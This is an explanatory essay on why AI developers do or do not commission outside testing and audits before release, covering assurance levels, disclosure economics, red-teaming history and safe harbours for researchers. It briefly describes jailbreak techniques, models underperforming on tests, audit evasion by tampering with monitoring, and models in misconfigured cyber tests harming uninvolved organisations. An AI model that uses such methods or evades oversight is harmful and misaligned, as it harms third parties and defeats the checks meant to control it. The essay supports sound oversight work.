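# Incentives for AI developers to commission outside testing and independent audits before releasing a model

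## What outside testing and auditing are, and why a developer may decline them

Outside testing and auditing are checks on an AI model, or on the company that made it, by people who do not work for that company. These outsiders try to find out what the model can do, whether its safeguards work, and whether the developer's public statements about safety are true. Checks before release matter most, because the developer can still repair a fault, add a safeguard or hold the model back. But developers largely decide for themselves whether to allow these checks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, participation was voluntary, a few developers accounted for most of it, and most evaluators got no more access than an ordinary customer.

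Many people now want to change this, in quite different ways. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, collects proposals for audits of particular uses of AI, private verifiers who would certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outsiders who work inside the company. It also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

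### Why large unsupervised models are hard to test

A large unsupervised model, more commonly called a large pretrained model, is a program that a developer trains on a very large amount of unlabelled data and then adapts to many uses. "Unlabelled" means that nobody has marked the right answers in the data. For a language model, the data are mostly text, and the training task is to predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it, so the actual next piece serves as the right answer. To predict well across text as varied as encyclopaedias, computer code and case law, the model has to learn a good deal about the subjects the text covers. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, and customers use the same model to draft contracts, write software or answer questions about their health. A company that trains the most capable of these models is called a frontier developer.

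A program that only sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious is fairly easy to test. A tester can collect photographs with known diagnoses, count the mistakes and be nearly finished. A large pretrained model is harder to test because it has no single job, and nobody wrote down in advance what it should be able to do. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that a developer would be unlikely to find all the important flaws even if it earnestly tried, because the range of possible behaviours and uses is vast and the model's inner workings are poorly understood. Users discovered many capabilities of earlier models only after release, by phrasing requests in new ways or connecting the model to other software. A clean test result therefore means only that these testers, with these methods and this many hours, did not find a fault.

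Standard tests are of limited use because models quickly become too capable for them and a developer can tune a model to pass. Anderljung and colleagues compare such tuning to Volkswagen's building cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Also, no single team has all the knowledge that testing requires. For example, judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes expertise that may exist only among a few government specialists.

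The developer must also decide what to test. A frontier developer rarely runs just one model. It has several versions in training, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even a fixed model behaves differently once the developer loosens a filter or lets it use a new tool. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a check that is right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, the public product may be well defended while the computers that store the model are not, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the safeguards the testers examined.

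### Evaluation, audit and public testing

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what a buyer or a government can conclude.

An evaluation is a test that measures what one version of a model can do or tends to do. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have evaluated models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these bodies identified safety problems that the developers addressed before releasing the models.

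An audit is a check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. An auditor may well run evaluations along the way, but has a different question to answer: did the company do what it said it did, and was that enough? When METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models, the object under review was the company's written case. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits of a frontier developer, at the lowest of their levels of assurance. (Three of their many co-authors work at METR.)

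Public testing is open to outsiders whom the developer has not individually hired. The clearest example is a bounty, in which the developer promises to pay anyone who reports a specified kind of fault. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) listed bounties for bias and safety faults separately from third-party auditing and red-team exercises. A bounty draws in far more people than a developer could hire, but they find only the faults they happen to look for, and nobody signs a conclusion at the end.

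Red-teaming, an attempt to make a model misbehave in order to find faults before they do harm, can be part of any of the three. A third party is a person or body that is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result. A company's internal audit department does not qualify, however independent it is of the product teams.

### What a checker can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about the model, and time separately. This is sensible because a developer can give outside testers plenty of one and little of the others.

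With black-box access, the checker sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much, since the outputs are concrete evidence about the system being audited and anyone with access can easily repeat a query. A black-box tester can find dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round the safeguards. The developer can make such testing much stronger without giving access to the model's internals. It can switch off the filters and supply a version that does not refuse requests, so that the tester sees what the model could do if the safeguards failed. It can also show the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, which helps a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming. A tester who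 must wait for the public release gets none of this. The safeguards hide the upper limit of the model's ability, and usage caps may allow too few runs for a statistically sound result.

Even good black-box testing can miss things, because the tester sees only the behaviour that somebody managed to draw out. Grey-box access gives the tester some of the model's internal information. For instance, the tester might receive the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, which makes measurements less noisy. These probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that an analyst can use them to reconstruct details of a model's size and design.

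An auditor with white-box access can inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), observe its internal activity as it runs, and train it further. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), this lets the auditor mount stronger attacks, study how the model arrives at its outputs, and use further training to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

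A checker cannot learn how the company behaves just by querying the model. If a developer ran ten tests and published only the three best results, for example, querying would not reveal it. The checker also needs access to training methods, code, data and internal test results, records of who approved a release and why, and interviews with the people involved. A checker who has read the internal results can also aim new tests at the model's weak points. An auditor can do little useful work without this access, though an evaluator can.

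Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Two years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny for the frontier models of the day, as long as GPT-4 spent in evaluation before release. With weeks instead of days, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix the tests that do not work and run them again, so they miss fewer real dangers and raise fewer false alarms. Developers also benefit from having fewer false alarms, though they perhaps undervalue this.

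Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems for a period. In 2026, a dispute arose over how much they may see and how much of that they may publish.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

"Audited" could mean anything from two weeks of queries to years of inspection, so Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion and what the auditor had to take on trust.

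| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought; some internal documents; a few interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
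| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; the company's full safety arguments; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
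| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The important change comes at AAL-3, where the auditor also tests whether the company is lying. At lower levels, the auditor looks for mistakes and carelessness and assumes that the company is honest. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results on a second run, and that the company followed its release procedure. It would take at least an AAL-3 audit to rule out a large training run that the company had not disclosed.

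Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 was achievable by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were very uncertain about both dates. They intend AAL-4 for agreements such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates. The levels are a first sketch, and no one yet knows whether two auditors working at the same level would reach the same verdict on the same company. Brundage and colleagues would like someone to fund research on this.

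### The developer's decision as an inequality

Suppose a developer has a model ready for release and an auditor has offered to check it. The company expects certain private benefits. Brundage and colleagues name several: the auditor may find a fault before it turns into an expensive incident, hesitant business and government customers may sign, and a good report may serve as evidence in court. Against these stand the auditor's fee, the cost of releasing later, and the chance that the auditor finds something bad. Write *B* for the private benefit, *F* for the fee, *D* for the cost of delay, *p* for the probability of a bad finding and *L* for what such a finding would cost the company. The developer commissions the audit if

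*B* > *F* + *D* + *p* × *L*

Here is an example with invented figures, all in millions of dollars. The fee is 2. The audit delays the release by three weeks, and each week costs 10 in lost sales. There is a 10% chance of a finding that would cost the company 50, and the company expects 15 in extra trust and sales. The cost is then

2 + (3 × 10) + (0.10 × 50) = 2 + 30 + 5 = 37

and with a benefit of 15 the developer would lose 22. It declines.

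Suppose the audit would also prevent an expected 100 in harm to other people, such as fraud victims or companies whose networks an attacker enters with the model's help. Even if every dollar of the developer's cost counts as a cost to society, the audit is worth 15 + 100 − 37 = 78. The developer still declines, because the 100 goes to people who have no part in the decision. Economists call such an effect an externality, and it can lead a developer to decline an audit without any malice or stupidity.

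Most of the cost is delay. The fee is what people tend to argue about, but a free audit would still leave this developer 20 worse off. With everything else unchanged the company breaks even at a delay of 0.8 weeks, a little under six days. (The figures are made up, so the resemblance to the week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 proves nothing.)

Outside testing has drawbacks for real developers that the example leaves out. Charnock and colleagues discuss two: leaks of trade secrets and the staff time spent on outsiders. They think developers can probably manage both with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a single staff member to deal with the evaluator. They add that companies already submit to outside assessments that no law requires, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. I find this inference weak, and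 the example shows why.

So far, companies have accepted mostly short, shallow testing, where *D* and *p* are small. This is weak evidence about whether they would accept months of grey-box work.

*L* may also be too high. If the fault is real, it may surface after release anyway and cost the company more then, so *L* should include only the extra cost of learning about it early. This argument is fair where customers would trace the harm back to the model. Otherwise, a company does better by not knowing, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that developers may have an incentive to avoid finding out. For some companies, *B* is close to zero. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not make outside deployment a priority and so has few customers to reassure.

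A government, an insurer or a large customer that wants a different answer can change it in four ways.

If the audit is required, the developer weighs its loss of 22 from complying against the expected penalty for refusing. A fine of 100 imposed on one offender in ten has an expected cost of 10, so the developer would still refuse. To make it comply, the expected penalty has to exceed 22.

It can reward the audit with anything worth more than 22 to the company, such as contracts open only to audited developers, cheaper insurance, or a safe harbour. A safe harbour is a legal promise to protect those who meet stated conditions from certain claims or penalties.

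The developer can cut the cost by having the auditor work alongside it during training. If the release then slips by only half a week, the cost falls to 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 and the developer comes out 3 ahead. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the rule is a release gate, which bars any release until the check is complete, or a periodic audit on a fixed calendar, which need not delay any release. The developer can also cut the cost in a bad way under an auditee-pays arrangement, where it chooses and pays its own auditor and can lower *p* by choosing a lenient one.

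Or it can make refusals visible, so that customers, investors and journalists hold them against the developer. If refusing would cost the developer more than 22, the audit is cheaper.

### The unravelling argument, and why it stalls

Economists have a well-known argument that none of this should be necessary, because buyers will notice a seller's silence and draw the right conclusion. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

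Suppose the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm is silent, buyers expect average quality and pay 50. A firm with quality 90 can earn 90 by proving its quality, so it discloses, as does every other firm above 50. Buyers now know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 50, and offer them 25. Every firm above 25 then discloses, and buyers offer the remaining silent firms 12.5. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. This process is called "unravelling", and it implies that a law forcing firms to disclose is a waste of money.

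Now let proof cost something. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the theory and the evidence, trace this version to work by Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1980 and by Boyan Jovanovic in 1982. Call the cost of verification *c*, and let *t* be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between proof and silence. If it proves its quality it keeps *t* − *c*. If it stays silent it gets the average quality of the silent firms, which run from 0 to *t*, so it gets *t*/2. Setting the two equal gives

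*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*

With *c* = 20, every firm of quality below 40 stays silent and sells at 20. A firm of quality 39 would net only 19 after paying for proof, so it stays silent, while a firm of quality 70 nets 50 and discloses its quality. The unravelling begins as before but stops with two in five firms still silent. At *c* = 50, the threshold reaches 100 and the unravelling never begins. Even excellent firms stay silent, so silence carries no stigma. For an AI developer, *c* may be large because it includes the delay and the risk of a bad finding as well as the fee.

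Jovanovic, as Dranove and Jin report, concludes that the law should not force the silent firms to disclose if cost is the only reason for their silence. In the example, the silent firms are worth 20 on average and buyers pay 20, so buyers are not overpaying on average. Compulsory proof would cost each of those firms 20 and only change which firms get which price. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) also leaves open whether sellers will do too little costly testing or too much. But Jovanovic's result concerns only buyers and sellers, and the case for compulsion returns if we include the 100 of harm to strangers from the audit example.

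Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the original result. Only one is about cost, and several of the others fit AI badly. The theory was developed for markets in general, and what follows applies it to AI, which the original work did not discuss.

The result holds only if sellers know their own quality, a dependence that Asseyer and Weksler emphasize in *Certification Design with Common Values*. An AI developer often does not know what its model can do until someone tests it, and sometimes not even then. Its silence may mean only that it has not tested the model, so a buyer cannot easily infer that the model is poor. A duty to publish can even discourage testing. A drug company that must disclose every finding about side effects might run fewer studies of them, and an AI developer might test less for the same reason.

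Buyers must also be willing to pay for any quality improvement. A company that buys a model to write its software will pay for fewer bugs, but it may pay little or nothing to make the model less useful to fraudsters abroad. And quality must lie on a single scale, but a model can be hard to misuse and easy to steal, so a buyer can't infer anything about one from a good result on the other.

Competition among a few large firms can also discourage disclosure. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that a firm with a good product may withhold information even when disclosure is free, because better-informed buyers can push rivals into a price war. Sometimes a whole industry has a reason not to disclose. Cigarette makers did not compete over whose product did less long-term harm, because the comparison would have reminded customers that all cigarettes were harmful. A firm with a good result today may also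 fear that customers will expect it to disclose the next one, which is a problem for a developer that often releases new models.

Perhaps the weakest assumption is that buyers notice when a seller publishes nothing and can understand what other sellers publish. Restaurants have usually not displayed their hygiene reports until a law required it, and diners kept eating there. AI developers' reports are harder to understand. Brundage and colleagues found that these reports sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them and often leave out the methods. Buyers therefore learn very little from seeing that one developer had an "external assessment" and another did not.

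*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues for a public registry of audit results, which would at least list developers that disclose nothing alongside those that have been audited. Evidence from other fields is mixed. One study it cites found that food businesses complied better with safety rules once inspection results became public, while others found similar schemes ineffective. A registry for AI would also have to record what the auditor could see and for how long. Otherwise, a company that allowed three weeks of black-box testing could claim the same credit as one that had opened its records for years.

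## Voluntary outside testing, from GPT-2 to the government institutes

OpenAI let outsiders study its language model GPT-2 in 2019, though no law required it to. Most outside testing since then has also been voluntary. Developers have opened their models to invited experts, university researchers, thousands of conference attendees and two governments. The developer has usually chosen which outsiders could test a model before release, how long they had, and which version they tested.

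### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 was a large unsupervised model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to invent news stories, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media, so it chose what it called a staged release. It had trained four versions, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and it released the smallest in February 2019, the next in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI used what it learned from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones.

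OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access to the model. Cornell University studied whether people believe disinformation written by a language model, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained copies of GPT-2 on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts to find out whether an extremist group could use the model to mass-produce propaganda in its own voice.

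OpenAI saw people discussing misuse online but found little sign that they had the skill or plans to carry it out. Cornell's work suggested that each increase in size did less than the last to help the model fool human readers. Solaiman and colleagues write that these findings, along with the good uses people had found for GPT-2, gave OpenAI the confidence to release the largest version.

They acknowledge that this evidence had a large gap, because OpenAI was watching public forums, where governments and serious criminals do not post their plans. OpenAI could also delay only its own model, and students at Brown University built and published a similar one. A staged release can fail by accident too. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

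Even so, GPT-2's outside researchers had something that later testers rarely got, which was time. The whole process took nine months.

### Invited experts and GPT-4

OpenAI began using outside red-teamers for its major releases in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited experts to attack early versions of the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks 41 of them by name and states that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI".

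That disclaimer is fair to the testers, who had no say in the release. It also shows that the exercise was far from an audit. The experts informed OpenAI's risk assessment, but OpenAI wrote it, and no outsider signed a conclusion about whether the model was safe enough.

METR, then called ARC Evals, also tested GPT-4 before release, but its work differed from that of invited experts. An invited expert might spend ten hours trying whatever seems promising, and may notice something nobody thought to test for. An evaluation organisation brings a set of tests that it may have spent thousands of hours building. Only the organisation can tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, because it can run the same tests on both.

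Outsiders had trouble judging either kind of work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including the one for GPT-4, and found that industry teams did not disclose all of their methods. Without knowing what the testers tried, readers can't conclude much when the testers don't find a problem.

### Thousands of testers at DEF CON

In August 2023, eight developers opened their models to public testing at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. In a White House account, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) calls this the first public event of its kind. The White House had announced the event in May and helped design the challenge.

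The models tested at the DEF CON generative AI challenge came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, each with a 50-minute slot and a randomly assigned model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. Across 21 challenges, they tried to make the models discriminate, fail at arithmetic, invent landmarks or reveal credit card details. Participants included 220 community college students, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*.

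Participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, presumably the ones they thought had worked. Judges accepted 76% of the attempts to elicit faulty mathematics, 61% of those for false geography and 45% of those for false legal information, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Participants found it harder to make the models break their own rules. The results show that a determined person can easily get a chatbot to make a mistake in arithmetic, but because participants chose which attempts to submit, the percentages are not error rates and don't show how often an ordinary user will meet a mistake.

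A less dramatic but perhaps more useful finding is that the most successful attacks looked like normal use, according to the organisers' report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Participants asked for a story, set up a role-play, or spoke with authority about something false until the model agreed. A customer can do the last of these by accident. Developers can't simply block such requests, because honest customers make them all the time.

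The published data do not show which company's model produced which output. The models were also not comparable, since some were research versions with little safety training and others had extra layers of filtering. Buyers therefore could not use the results to choose the safer product, so no company could lose customers to a rival because of them. This probably made it easier for eight competitors to take part, but it also meant that a company gained nothing by performing well.

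People from Cohere and Google helped write the report, and the organisers sent it to all their partners for review before publication. The report says the analysis was done independently. The event also came too late to affect the release of most of these models. CyberScoop described it as exposing gaps in the safety systems of models already on the market.

At the following year's DEF CON, the organisers asked participants to find flaws that the model card did not mention, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. A model card is a short document that describes what a model should do and where it falls short. Checking a model against its card makes public testing a little more like an audit, because testers are checking claims that could be false.

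Governments have also tried the format. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a late-2024 pilot for the US standards agency NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Singapore's first challenge had people from nine Asian countries look for stereotypes in English and regional languages. Its 2026 challenge had more than 80 participants from 14 countries look for data leaks in AI applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). A developer's staff in California would probably struggle to find an insulting stereotype in Thai or Tamil, so a crowd can do that work better.

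### Promises to governments, and what came of them

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They also promised to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, as Harrington and Vermeulen recount in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024). The commitments set no minimum time or level of access, so a company could have kept its promise on testing by giving a few experts a few days with the model.

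In 2023, some developers also promised the British government "early or priority access" to models, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). An executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to send their red-teaming results to the US government, but it did not require outsiders to do the red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

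By the spring of 2024, companies were still hardly using external evaluators to look for dangerous capabilities before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but had received no special access to a new model since. Google was a partial exception, as it paid outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and let them turn down the safety filters. Harrington and Vermeulen looked at six developers that August and found that those that involved outsiders before release mostly did so on risks they already prioritized. This is a serious limitation because developers most need outside help with the risks they have not thought about.

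Outside testing improved once governments had their own testers. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both.

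A government institute has some advantages over a private evaluator. It doesn't need the developer's money, and it can call on specialists with security clearances who know things about weapons that university labs don't. But under these agreements it can't demand access to a model or stop a release.

Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems and that developers dealt with them before release. This is the best evidence that voluntary outside testing does some good. But in each case the developer decided what counted as a sufficient fix, and an institute would have no formal way to require one if the developer rejected its findings.

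The testing that followed was more frequent than in early 2024 but still brief. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of late 2026, the arrangements remain voluntary, including the White House Accord that several AI companies signed in September. Most recently, some outside evaluators have gained access much like an employee's, which the next section discusses.

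### What testers give in return for access

An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation can't bargain very hard. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, shows the terms unusually clearly. The partner paid nothing for the model but could use it only for approved research. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval.

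OpenAI could withhold that approval only on safety grounds, which protected the partner because OpenAI could not refuse merely to avoid embarrassment. However, OpenAI decided what counted as a safety ground, and the summary mentions no outside referee. There is a good argument for some such power, since a paper that explained exactly how to make GPT-2 write convincing terrorist propaganda could do harm. But a paper showing that a model is dangerous will often contain something dangerous to publish, so this power makes it easiest to block the findings most worth publishing.

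A tester may withhold criticism even when its contract lets it publish. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that auditors might fear losing early access to the next model if they share unflattering results about this one. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. The developer would still choose when to release the model, but could no longer deny a critic early access. This reform seems easy to carry out, but developers would have to agree to it, and those with the most to hide would presumably be the last to agree.

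Testers also accept whatever version of the model the developer gives them, with or without its filters. If it is an early version, the developer may change it before release and can still truthfully announce that outsiders tested the model, even though customers use a different version.

Developers have their own complaints. Anthropic said working with METR took significant science and engineering support from its staff. Some people in the industry think outside evaluators are slow and the company's own researchers are far better at drawing out what a model can do. They may well be right about the second point, since those researchers have the model every day and the outsiders have had it for a week. But this is mostly a reason to give outsiders more time and help. The researchers' skill also doesn't show a customer or a government whether they reported everything they found.

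### Public testing and the threat of a ban

After release, anyone with an account can test a model, and a developer can encourage this by offering a bounty for faults. It can also release the product as a preview and ask users to report problems, as OpenAI did with the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022. A preview does not delay the release, which makes it far more attractive to the developer than an audit. But the testers are members of the public, so any fault they find has already reached the public.

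This kind of testing finds many faults. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some that outside researchers found in released models. Some researchers got around safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. Others found that customers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service, and that the developer could not detect it.

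Most of this work breaks developers' terms of service, which forbid users to seek out harmful outputs. The terms are meant to stop people who want those outputs for their own sake, but they also apply to a researcher who has to ask a model for hate speech to find out whether it will produce any. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney did this most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

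A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that covers bypassing technical locks. Companies have used the first law against security researchers. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking.

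These threats affect research even if nobody carries them out. Some researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder subjects or shared results only with friends. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. That choice is sensible for each researcher, but closed models, which may have many more users, can get less scrutiny than their importance warrants. The sample leaves out people who gave up on such research, so the problem may be larger than it looks.

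### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer researchers a legal safe harbour and a technical one. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's published rules for disclosing faults. The technical safe harbour is a promise to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to restore any suspended by mistake.

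In return, researchers would have to report faults promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), leave other people's data alone, and avoid harming users or disrupting systems. The protection would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, not just traditional security holes such as access to someone else's account. Several companies already had safe harbours for security research, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so their promises gave little protection to researchers whose findings embarrassed the company.

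A safe harbour protects people based on their conduct, so criminals could not qualify just by calling themselves researchers. Anyone who claimed it would have to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules. A fraudster who used the model to write scam emails and reported nothing could not show this, and the safe harbour would not protect anyone from criminal charges.

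This reply works well for lawsuits, which are slow, but less well for account bans. A developer that sees someone asking for instructions to make a nerve agent has to decide at once whether to cut them off. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from criminals is the hard part, and offer two solutions. Universities or non-profit bodies could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could suspend accounts first but run a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers.

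Advance approval would also answer the objection that companies don't have the staff to vet thousands of applicants. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But a company could still choose only friendly universities, so the choice of intermediaries matters as much as the choice of researchers did before. The appeals process is easier to set up and leaves the developer free to act in an emergency, but it would do little to help a researcher whose account is frozen for three months.

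OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. The change came quickly and placed little burden on OpenAI, but progress elsewhere was slower. In August 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen still found that few developers had a sufficient appeals process and that existing safe harbours might not remove the legal risk.

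A safe harbour mainly protects testing after release, but it also gives developers less reason to avoid looking for faults before release, because outsiders who can test freely and publish will probably find them anyway.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

To report a jailbreak that works on five companies' models, a researcher has to find five reporting channels, work out whether each accepts this kind of fault, and fill in five different forms. Many researchers post such jailbreaks on social media instead.

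In 2025, a group including several people behind the safe harbour proposed coordinated flaw reporting, an idea from software security. Researchers would use a standard report. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws and protect the people who sent them, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company affected. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of the reporting system after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

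They also surveyed 12 existing reporting channels, only three of which let the reporter stay anonymous. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Google defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three of them in its vulnerability programme. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

The new form begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the system does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the images can be a crime, even as evidence. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required. The reporter can then download the report or send it to a chosen list of developers, public agencies and databases.

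Developers wanted more detail than researchers wanted to give. A company that receives a complaint about "Claude" can't do much until it knows which version the person used, in which mode, and whether they reached it through Anthropic's website or another company's product. The form therefore keeps most of the detailed questions optional and shows people only the ones that fit their case, though some reports will still be too vague to use.

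A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a security risk, because it would be very useful to an attacker, so the system keeps no central copy of the reports. This deals well with the risk from the system itself, but a report sent to ten organisations can still leak from any of them.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with each other, even when the same flaw probably affects several of their models, and a better reporting form can't make competitors cooperate. Kolt and colleagues had earlier proposed that only developers that contribute information about risks should receive it from the others. Commercial details about how a model works would go only to the government. This exchange would give companies a selfish reason to report, which most voluntary schemes don't. It would work best among companies whose models are similarly advanced, since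 a developer well ahead of the rest might expect to learn little from them and prefer not to report.

It is also too early to know whether the shared form leads to more repairs. Its designers have watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws, and fixed the parts that confused the researchers. The designers have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to respond faster. Reporting a flaw on the form does not oblige the developer to fix it.

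### Who pays when a test goes wrong

In a cyber evaluation, testers ask a model to break into computers set up for the purpose. In 2026, some outside cyber tests were misconfigured, and models harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic temporarily halted outside cyber evaluations of its models.

The organisations are the first to suffer. They have to find out what happened, repair their systems and perhaps notify their customers, although they never agreed to the test and received nothing for it. The test itself harmed strangers, though the usual argument for outside testing is that it protects them from the developer's product.

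A safe harbour like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed would not fully protect researchers from lawsuits, because a developer can promise not to sue but can't give up someone else's right to sue. If someone else did sue, the proposal offers only that the developer would make known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

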